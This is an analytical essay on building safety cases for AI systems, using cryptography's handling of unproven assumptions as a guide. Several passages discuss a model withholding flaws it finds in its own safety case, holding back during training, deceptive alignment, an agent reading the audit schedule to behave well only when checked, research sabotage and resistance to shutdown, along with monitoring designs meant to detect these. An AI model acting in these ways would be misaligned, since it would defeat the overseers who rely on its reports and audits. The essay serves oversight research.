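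Developers can at least measure how results change as the gap widens. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the solver learned to fool it faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic nearly restored the earlier accuracy. A trend over several gaps is better evidence about the next model than one good result, but it could still break when the debaters gain a new ability, such as deliberately holding back. Tests on a model too weak to hold back strategically are therefore almost no evidence that a stronger one won't.

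### AI as the attacker

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that scrutiny by AI strengthens cryptography. She thinks people should trust a system because it has withstood serious attack and can adapt to new discoveries, and AI makes the attacks more serious. She wants AI companies to coordinate with governments and cryptographers before disclosing dangerous results, but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, and the article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

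The arithmetic supports her. If AI raises d from 0.3 to 0.9, credence in a scheme that survives should rise from 85% to 98% in the example above. Schemes that don't survive can fail before anyone depends on them, as HAWK did. The benefit is smaller for cryptography already in use, because attackers may find the weakness before everyone has switched to another scheme.

Her argument carries over to alignment only in part. Anyone with the right knowledge can check an attack on a cipher, and the AI that finds it usually has no stake in whether the cipher is safe. A model that tests the safety case for its own deployment might have a stake in the result. If it had a goal that a flaw would help it pursue, it could find the flaw and say nothing. So d is the chance that the model finds the flaw multiplied by the chance that it reports the flaw once found. If a model would find 90% of flaws but report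 only 10% of those it found, d would be 0.09, and a clean report would raise the developer's credence only from 80% to 81%.

Planted flaws would not reveal this problem, because the model could report every planted flaw it recognised and keep quiet about a real one. The model's reports of flaws are still useful, but the developer should treat its silence as only weak evidence that there are none. The reports also need checking, because critics in Kenton's experiments with a weakened judge invented quotations and errors when they were rewarded for winning. A developer should therefore pay or reward testers only for flaws that someone else has confirmed.

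The model's motives matter less for a purely mathematical assumption, because a computer can check a proof or refutation. For claims about the model itself, it would be better to use testers from another developer, or weaker models that the developer has more reason to trust. These testers may be less capable, but one that finds half the flaws and reports every flaw it finds has a d of 0.5, compared with 0.09 for the highly capable model that withholds flaws.

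### Challenges, prizes and published failures

A public challenge could bring in attackers who think differently from the developer's staff. To test the assumption that a model hasn't avoided high-reward strategies, the developer could give outsiders access to the trained debaters and the judge, and pay anyone who found a strategy that earned much more reward. To test the judges, it could pay for arguments that make them accept false answers to questions with known solutions. Both challenges would be easy to score.

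An unclaimed prize for breaking an assumption may mean that hundreds of experts failed or that nobody tried, so the organisers would also need to record who took part, what access they had and how much time and computing power they used.

Publishing failed attempts would help for the same reason. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that an AI company has tried to refute a conjecture with a model whose d is 0.9, and they are sure it would have announced a success. The company's silence raises their credence in the conjecture from 80% to 88%, but an announcement that it had tried and failed would raise it to 98%. Companies could provide this evidence at almost no cost, since they have already paid for the attempt. If they keep some successful attacks secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI are now doing with the details of their latest cryptographic findings, outsiders can infer much less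 from silence.

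## Arguments that survive the failure of one assumption

If thorough testing still leaves a lot of doubt about an assumption, the developer can try to make less of the safety argument depend on it. Cryptographers do this by combining two encryption schemes so that an attacker has to break both.

### Combining two encryption schemes

Two computers need a shared key before they can exchange secret messages. With a key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM), the sender uses the receiver's public key to create a random session key and a ciphertext. The receiver uses a private key to recover the session key from the ciphertext.

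Giacon, Heuer and Poettering (2018), in *KEM Combiners*, show how to run several KEMs side by side and merge the results. With two KEMs, the sender gets keys k₁ and k₂ and ciphertexts c₁ and c₂, and sends both ciphertexts. Both sides then compute

K = H(k₁, k₂, c₁, c₂),

where H is a hash function. If H behaves like a random function, anyone who lacks even one of the inputs can't tell K from a random number. An attacker who breaks the second scheme learns k₂ but still lacks k₁.

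Adding k₁ and k₂ bit by bit would be simpler, but it is safe only against an attacker who listens without tampering with messages. Suppose an attacker who has broken the second scheme sends the receiver the original c₁ with a new second ciphertext whose key the attacker knows. If the attacker can learn the session key the receiver computes, subtracting the known key gives k₁. The attacker can already recover k₂, and so can compute the original session key. Hashing the ciphertexts prevents this because changing either one produces an unrelated key.

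The combined scheme needs two public keys, two ciphertexts and the computation for both KEMs. The second KEM can add little overhead if it is small. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues) defines three hybrids for TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Each combines ML-KEM, the lattice standard, with an older elliptic-curve method. In the smallest, the elliptic-curve part adds 32 bytes to ML-KEM's 1,184-byte public key.

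The two halves of a hybrid still share some assumptions. Connolly, Barnes and Grubbs (2026) write in *Hybrid PQ/T Key Encapsulation Mechanisms* that a hybrid is secure if at least one half and the combiner (the function that merges the keys) are secure. In their default design, both private keys come from one random seed, so anyone who stole the seed would have both. Giacon and colleagues consider it acceptable to rely on a shared hash function because quantum computers should do only limited damage to it. They also describe a combiner that uses both a hash function and a cipher and remains secure if one of them is less than ideal.

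How much a hybrid helps also depends on the attacker. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve half, leaving only ML-KEM, whose structure the November lattice attack exploits. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret affect elliptic curves, ML-KEM would still protect the messages. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages hybrids whose parts have different mathematical foundations. A scheme based on error-correcting codes would add a second defence against quantum computers, although Barak puts codes and lattices in the same family, so they could share a weakness.

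### Several arguments for one conclusion

A safety case can have several argument legs, each meant to support the conclusion without the others. The case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had two legs for the software in its main protection system. One relied on the quality of the design process and the other on direct examination of the finished software.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculated how much a second leg helps. In their example, each leg's assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and the evidence leaves a 10% doubt even if the assumption is true. One leg alone therefore gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confidence. With two legs, the remaining doubt is at most

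α(1 − r) + r,

where α is the 10% doubt about the evidence and r is the chance that both assumptions are false.

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

The formula pessimistically assumes that two sound legs are no more convincing than one, so confidence can't exceed 90%. Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions would be independent. Engineers who found that their tests didn't represent real use would also have reason to doubt their specification, because both mistakes suggest that they misunderstood the system. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made shared mistakes of this kind.

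The effect of a shared assumption is easy to calculate. Suppose, for illustration, that each leg has a 30% chance of failing. If the legs are independent, both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Now suppose that both rely on one assumption with a 20% chance of being false. For each leg's total to remain 30%, it must have a 12.5% chance of failing for its own reasons when the shared assumption is true. The chance that both fail is then

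0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%.

| Number of legs | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

The second leg is worth having, but further legs add almost nothing, so the developer would do better to work on the shared assumption. Reducing its chance of being false from 20% to 10% would lower the two-leg argument's chance of failure to about 11%.

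For the research agent, one leg of the safety argument might be that debate training made the agent honest, and another that audits would catch any sabotage. If the same judge model decides the debates and reviews the audited work, a single systematic error in its judgement could defeat both legs. Using human auditors would make a shared error less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because the judge model learned to imitate human judgement.

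### When good news lowers confidence

Adding a leg to a safety argument can even make its conclusion less credible. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a safety case for software that must fail less than once in 1,000 uses. One leg relies on tests and the other on a proof that the software meets its specification. The tests need an oracle, a person or program that decides whether each output is correct. An engineer who misunderstood the system could easily have made the same mistake in both the oracle and the specification.

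In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a doubt of about 12% and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a real improvement, although multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would give 1.4%. With a different set of starting beliefs, the result is much stranger:

| Evidence | Confidence in the software |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| A successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
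| Both | 96.7% |

Adding a successful proof to the clean tests multiplies the doubt by almost 90. In this example, the assessor gives software built to a correct specification only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so a proof of perfection should rarely succeed. But under the model's pessimistic assumption, a proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong. A successful proof therefore raises the chance of a wrong specification from 0.03% to nearly 4%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, and a wrong oracle is assumed never to report a failure, so the clean tests provide no reassurance in that case.

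Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs, and they say some of the starting values look unrealistic. The effect is still worth watching for whenever a broken check would make a good result more likely. Suppose the research agent is expected to make one error in every 1,000 actions, and the auditors find none in 10,000. At the expected error rate, a working audit would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding none. The agent may be much better than expected, or the audit may not be working. Planting some errors would show whether the auditors notice them, but not whether the agent knows where the auditors will look.

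### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques to see whether the same conditions would defeat them. The seven conditions they considered, or failure modes, include sudden jumps in ability, collusion between AI systems, and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. They reasoned from how each technique works and from published research, without running experiments.

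The table gives the number of overlaps in their results for some pairs. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns of network activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

| Techniques | Failure modes that affect both, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Training on AI feedback, weak-to-strong training | 6 |
| Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback | 5 |
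| Debate, training on human feedback | 4 |
| Debate, representation engineering | 1 |

The techniques that are easiest to add to current training share the most failure modes. Debate and representation engineering share only one, which is that a model may generalise dangerously from its alignment training. That problem affects every technique studied except Scientist AI, a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but don't pursue goals.

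Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are doubtful. For example, the table marks a technique called iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, while their text says it may be vulnerable to both. More importantly, they credit debate with overcoming deceptive alignment because of theorems in which honest strategies win. But the debate safety case also assumes that the model doesn't avoid rewarding strategies during training, and a deceptive model might avoid them. If so, debate and representation engineering would both be vulnerable to deceptive alignment, and the pair would provide much less protection than the table suggests.

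Combining safety techniques can still help when their failure modes partly overlap, provided the techniques are compatible. Dung and Mai find "a notable degree of variation" between techniques. They also define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques that share one needn't fail together. If a condition gives each an independent 50% chance of failing, both fail only 25% of the time under that condition. But developers can't multiply the techniques' overall failure rates to get the chance that they all fail.

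### Margins and limits on deployment

When an argument assumes a quantity, such as the effort an attack requires or the rate of errors, a safety margin can protect the argument if the estimate is somewhat wrong. For example, the Cryptography Incident Review Group advises adopters of the new lattice standards to choose the highest security level their application can support.

How much a margin helps depends on what goes wrong. Suppose breaking a scheme with an n-bit key takes 2^(n/2) steps, so that breaking a 256-bit key takes 2¹²⁸. Doubling the key length raises this to 2²⁵⁶. If someone then finds an attack that takes 2^((log₂ n)²) steps, breaking the doubled key takes only 2⁸¹, and the key would need about 2,500 bits to bring this back up to 2¹²⁸.

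The developer of the research agent can also add a margin by limiting each batch to 100 actions instead of 1,000. With 1,000 actions, the bound on the chance of a ruined batch was 2%, but it would be 20% if the error rate were ten times higher than assumed. With 100 actions, the bound is 0.2%, or 2% at the higher error rate. This margin doesn't help if a single bad action can do the damage.

Deployment limits can also reduce the harm when an assumption is completely false. The earlier estimate for the debate safety case put the total risk at 2.1%, assuming a 5% chance of harm if any of the four assumptions failed. If the developer lets the agent work only on research that people will repeat before relying on it, and this cuts the 5% to 0.5%, the total falls to about 0.2%. To get the same reduction by strengthening the argument alone, the developer would have to be about 96% sure that all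 four assumptions hold.

Such limits make the agent less useful, and they also depend on assumptions, such as that staff will repeat the research under deadline pressure. But they help no matter which of the four assumptions is false.

### Parts that can be replaced

If a developer can quickly replace a part that relied on a false assumption, the harm has less time to build up. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends designing systems so that individual encryption schemes can be replaced quickly. It also urges standards bodies to approve more schemes with diverse designs, even if some are less efficient, so that users have alternatives.

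Replacing a cryptographic algorithm can take years. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has spent almost a decade helping to move the industry to post-quantum cryptography (Cloudflare, 2026). In December 2026 it brought its own deadline for the switch forward from 2029 to 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their critical systems before their other systems. Ryan advises users of the lattice standards to prepare for a new key size or algorithm.

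A new scheme also protects only new messages. An attacker who has recorded old ones could decrypt them after breaking the old scheme. Ryan explains that this makes it more urgent to deploy post-quantum schemes for key agreement than for signatures.

Dung and Mai suggest keeping alignment methods in reserve too. If models began to resist shutdown, for example, a developer could switch to a training method designed to prevent that. But replacing part of a training process doesn't change a model it has already produced. If the judge in a debate system turns out to be biased, the developer can install another judge in a day, but the agent has already learned to satisfy the old one and needs retraining.

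If the agent sabotaged a study last year, retraining the agent won't correct the study or any work that relied on it. The developer therefore needs a record of where each result was used and a safe interim plan, such as using an older model or pausing the research.

### Which failures would give warning?

A replacement for a failed assumption is useful only if somebody notices the failure. RAND's planners chose signposts to detect such failures. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold taken from a claim in the safety case. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car detects at least 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres (an invented figure). If the measured rate drops to 99%, the claim is false even if the car has never hit anyone. The manufacturer then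 has to fix the car or revise the safety case, which must stay up to date for as long as the car is in use.

The threshold has to balance false alarms against delayed detection. In the research-agent example, suppose auditors check 200 random actions a week and raise an alarm if they find at least two errors. At the expected error rate of one in 1,000, they would raise a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rose to one in 100, they would have about an 84% chance of raising the alarm within two weeks. The developer should decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm, for example by suspending the agent until someone finds the cause.

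The next table judges how likely several of the assumptions in this example are to give a warning.

| Assumption | What might reveal that it is false | Warning before harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training keeps up with changes in the work | More errors in the audits | Likely, if the errors start small |
| Stable arguments exist for the questions asked | Low rewards for the prover, or no answer | Yes, and the main loss is usefulness |
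| Sabotage takes many bad actions | A near miss from a single action | Possible, but the first sign could be the damage itself |
| Judges make few systematic errors | Wrong verdicts on questions with known answers | Only for errors that also appear on those questions |
| The generator that picks the audits is unpredictable | A published attack | Only if whoever finds the attack reports it |
| The agent cannot read the audit key | A record of access to the key | Only if the agent cannot avoid or alter the record |
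| The model has not avoided rewarding strategies | Another model finds a much better strategy | Unlikely |

In the worst cases, an assumption's failure makes the measurements look better. An agent that can read the audit key will behave well whenever the auditors are checking, so the error rate they measure will fall. The same is true of deceptive alignment, because the model behaves well until people can no longer stop it. An indicator based on the model's behaviour could stay below its threshold until the harm begins.

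For these assumptions, the developer can't rely on noticing a failure and then replacing the failed part, so it needs a separate argument leg or a limit on deployment from the start. Public information can help with the hardness assumption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has asked AI companies to report which cryptographic systems they attacked, which ones they failed to break and how much effort they spent. If a company stopped reporting on a system it had attacked regularly, that might be a reason to investigate.

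Developers can sometimes make a silent failure visible. For instance, they could leave a false audit schedule where the agent would find it only by searching files it has no reason to open. Auditors would then check all the work, including the actions the schedule marks as unaudited. If errors clustered in those actions, the agent would almost certainly have read the schedule. An even spread of errors would be much weaker evidence that it had not, because a capable agent might recognise the decoy and ignore it.

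## Telling decision-makers what is unproven

The people who approve a deployment, such as a board committee, a chief executive or a regulator, seldom read the whole safety argument, and most of them couldn't check a proof about debate training. They can still decide sensibly if they have an assumption register, a short list with one entry for each load-bearing assumption.

### What an entry contains

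An entry starts with an exact statement of the assumption, because a phrase like "the model is honest" could mean many things. It classifies the assumption as a conjecture, an empirical claim or a modelling claim, since the type determines what evidence could settle it. It also lists who believes the assumption and why, and gives a credence or a reason for not giving one. It ends with what happens if the assumption is false, what would reveal that it is false, and who is watching for it.

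The table shows a completed entry for one assumption in the debate safety case, that the model did not avoid strategies that earn reward during training. The company, its staff and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | In the training run that produced version 3, neither debater passed up a strategy that it could have carried out and that would have raised its average reward by more than 2%. |
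| Kind | Empirical. The claim covers version 3 only and lapses when the company retrains the model. |
| Who believes it, and why | The training team, because a frozen debater lost only 0.5% of its reward when its opponent trained further. The test team is less sure, because the opponent is a copy of the same model and may be holding back too. |
| Credence | Training team 80%, test team 60%. Both figures are judgements, because nobody has records of how often such claims fail. |
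| If it is false | The theorem no longer limits the agent's error rate, and the chance of serious harm rises from 0.01% to about 5%. |
| What would show it false | Another model or an outside tester finds a strategy that earns over 2% more. Normal use would probably give no warning. |
| Who is watching | The head of the test team repeats the search after every update and has the authority to suspend the agent. |

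The two teams disagree, but the decision may not depend on which is right. With the other three credences from the earlier worked estimate, the total chance of serious harm is 2.1% on the training team's figure and 2.8% on the test team's. Even if everyone were certain that this assumption was true, the total would fall only to 1.4%. A board that accepts at most 0.1% can therefore refuse, or demand safeguards that limit the harm, without settling the teams' disagreement.

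Sometimes an author has no basis for assigning a credence to an assumption. For example, experts disagree about the no-coincidence conjecture, and the usual axioms may be unable to settle it. The author can then explain in the entry why the credence is missing, and state how sure the decision-maker would need to be that the assumption holds. For the four debate assumptions together, that figure was 98.2%.

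Words are a poor substitute for numbers when describing how likely an assumption is to hold. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior member of the group, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved that wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

AI companies' risk reports have a similar problem. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic was describing it as low. The estimate has presumably gone up, but someone who reads only the two conclusions can't tell whether it has doubled or risen tenfold.

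### How cryptographers reported a weakened assumption

On 30 November 2026 the Cryptography Incident Review Group issued a statement about Anthropic's lattice algorithm, which had weakened a belief behind the new post-quantum standards but threatened nobody's data. The statement is about a page long and covers most of what a register entry should.

The group starts with the practical effect, stating in italics that, against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones. The next paragraph explains the asymptotic effect: security would grow more slowly than expected if engineers scaled the standards up in a certain way. Footnotes contain the formulas and an admission that the group used AI models to help estimate how much computation the attack needs.

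The group also lists what Anthropic did not find, such as a better attack on unstructured lattices. It attributes these negative results to Anthropic without vouching for them, but treats them, together with some supporting theory, as "meaningful evidence" that mainstream unstructured systems are secure. The strength of these results as evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked for attacks, which is one reason the group wants AI companies to report their failed attacks.

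In its statement, the group says it expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but that it is an open question whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break real systems. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because delay would leave people relying on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. The recommendation requires only that the new standards be better than what they replace, not certainty that they are secure. It held up well, since five days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced their unnamed weaknesses in existing cryptography, which made delay look worse.

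The group gives no probability that the attack will become practical. Two weeks after first seeing the papers, it may have had no basis for an estimate, but it could have said so. It also calls on "researchers" to keep assessing the threat without naming anyone or setting a date for a second look.

Ryan's guide to the same result gives separate answers to three groups of readers. He tells cryptography researchers that they have a new line of attack to explore, people who run post-quantum systems that standards bodies might change their advice, and everyone else that they can ignore the news for now. He answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the result breaks the standards, and expects experts to need weeks or months to work out what it means. A register could also address each group of readers separately, since a board member and an engineer need different things from the same entry.

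Anthropic's own announcements are less balanced, although its July account of the HAWK attack clearly says that no production software would have to change and that the other attack, on AES, worked only against a reduced version. The December statement by Anthropic and OpenAI lowers confidence in some existing cryptography and raises it in the replacement, on the grounds that the new standards use different mathematics without the same weaknesses. That may well be true, but the companies mention the lattice papers only to say that they are unrelated. Someone who read nothing else would not learn that those papers exploit the kind of structure the new standards use. The review group's readers would know this and could still reach the same decision.

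### What AI developers disclose

Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, so she thinks much of the talk about auditing safety claims is premature. Two documents partly address her complaint.

Google DeepMind set out the assumptions behind its research plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). There are five:

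- Developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way.
- AI abilities will not stop at the human level.
- Nobody knows when very powerful systems will arrive, but it could be soon.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would speed up AI further.
- Abilities will grow without large sudden jumps relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort.

Shah and colleagues give evidence for each assumption and explain how it affects the plan. The plan probably depends most on the last assumption. They intend to test safety methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next, which won't work if a small increase in computing power produces a huge increase in ability. The assumption is about inputs rather than calendar time, so a year of very fast progress would not refute it if computing power and research effort had grown just as fast.

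These are good entries for a research plan, though Shah and colleagues argue for them without giving credences. They also concern the future of AI in general, so someone deciding whether to release a particular model would need further entries about that model, such as whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to that. Its argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims and a section on limitations. One claim is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, and each is weaker, with such misalignment rated "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely".

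Four weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are at least partly independent. Two of these reasons, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the new ones, could both be wrong if models behave well whenever they recognise a test. Anthropic includes this possibility in its list of limitations, where it says that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A register entry would put this warning next to the claims it applies to.

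### Agreeing for a different reason

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic's argument also begins with limits on what its models can do covertly, so the two sides differ partly in emphasis.

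The difference still matters to anyone deciding about the next model. If the risk is low because training made the models trustworthy, similar training might make the next one trustworthy too. If it is low because the models aren't capable enough to do serious harm, that reassurance weakens as they become more capable, even if training goes well. A board told only that the company and its reviewer agree that the risk is low wouldn't know when to reassess it.

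METR (2026) had done something similar in March, when it reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about whether to keep the model in use, but nobody could have had it when deciding whether to release the model.

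Agreement about the level of risk can also hide disagreement about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

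Outsiders can't always see the evidence behind these judgements. For a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep useful information from competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is a sensible compromise because readers at least learn how much they are missing.

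Omitted evidence may change how much confidence an assumption deserves. In the October review, examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who has to leave evidence out of a register should therefore record whether it raises or lowers confidence in the assumption.

### The European requirement

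The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, now calls for part of a register. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies that follow it are complying with the EU's AI Act, so companies have an incentive to do so.

Before releasing a model, a company has to give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must also describe any "reasonably foreseeable conditions" in which that justification "would no longer hold". The company has to update the report if one of those conditions comes about, or after other events such as a serious incident, a near miss, or a discovery that undermines the tests it relied on. For its most capable models, a company generally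 has to update the report at least every six months.

This wording easily covers an open conjecture. Anyone who writes "assuming the generator is unpredictable" can foresee that somebody might predict its output, so the company would have to list that condition and act if it occurred. The requirement is much less useful against an assumption nobody has noticed, such as the one about installing Wi-Fi keys. Measure 7.2 also doesn't require the company to estimate how likely the conditions are or explain how anyone would detect them. A condition such as "the model hid its abilities during training" could occur without triggering an update, because nobody would know.

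The only assumptions the code explicitly requires in this report are about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. A company could meet that requirement without mentioning judges' biases or exploration during training, though both might belong under Measure 7.2. The AI Office receives the full report, redacted only where national security law requires it, but the public may get only a summary.

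### Do safety cases hide doubt?

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the previous year. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a hot air pipe. He thought the safety case had been the best chance to catch the danger.

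Haddon-Cave blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company presented the work as finished without telling its customer how much it had left open. The Ministry of Defence's project team didn't read the reports carefully. It later dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated the fire risk from the hot pipe as tolerable.

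The documents recorded plenty of doubt, but it never reached the people who had to act on it. A sentence on the first page stating that most of the hazards were still unresolved might have helped them, though a longer register would not have.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather they start by trying to show that the system is unsafe, as a good hazard analysis does.

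Defenders can reply that Haddon-Cave wanted shorter safety cases that people could understand, not to abolish them, and suggested calling them risk cases. Confirmation bias also occurs without safety cases. American aircraft certification doesn't depend on a safety case, yet Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX relied on an untested belief about how pilots would react. Some defenders have changed their methods in response to the criticism. Hawkins has safety case authors look for ways the system could be unsafe, and Assurance 2.0 keeps the objections in the case as defeaters and residual doubts.

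These replies are weaker against the charge of bias than against the claim that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. A developer who wants to release a model has the same motive to play down a doubt whether it appears in an argument, a hazard log or a register. It would help if someone outside the project wrote the parts of each register entry that describe the doubts and the consequences of failure. The person approving the system could also explain, before signing, what would happen if each assumption were false, since someone who can't explain this hasn't understood what they are accepting.

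### Summaries and the word "proof"

Even a careful statement gets shorter as people pass it on. The web address of an article about HAWK in The Hacker News contains the words "Claude AI just cracked post quantum". The article explains that HAWK was one of nine candidates for a standard, and that HAWK-256 was a practice target for codebreakers, while HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 were the versions meant to meet NIST's security levels. Far more people will have seen the link than read these details.

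Specialists lose caveats too. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein quotes a June 2026 defense of using ML-KEM without an older method alongside it. Its writer argued that no known attack exploited the scheme's module structure "at these parameters" better than general methods did, and cited a reduction, "granted, an asymptotic" one, that RSA lacks. After November the first claim is still true, but only because of the words "at these parameters". The second is weaker than it sounds, since an asymptotic reduction may guarantee nothing at the key sizes people use. A manager who remembered only that lattices have a proof and RSA doesn't would have lost the most important caveat, that the reduction is asymptotic.

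A short summary can still include the doubt along with the conclusion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) headed his discussion of the October review "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading omits METR's reason, but anyone who repeats it passes on both.

Calling a conditional guarantee a "proof of safety" leaves out all its caveats. Mathematicians can speak this loosely to colleagues, who know that a theorem has hypotheses. A minister or a board member probably doesn't know this and will think the matter is settled. Koblitz and Menezes made this complaint about "provable security", and it applies even more to AI, where fewer people have examined the assumptions.

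The name would still be wrong if mathematicians proved every conjecture involved, because no theorem will establish most of a debate system's assumptions, which are about the model, the judges and the work it does.

"Proof" is the right word for the theorem, as long as the conditions appear in the same sentence. Using the invented figures from the worked estimate, a developer could write: "We estimate a 2.1% chance of serious harm. We have proved that the chance is at most 0.01% if four assumptions hold, but we are only 58% sure that they all do." The overall risk comes first because a journalist or a busy executive may repeat only the first sentence.
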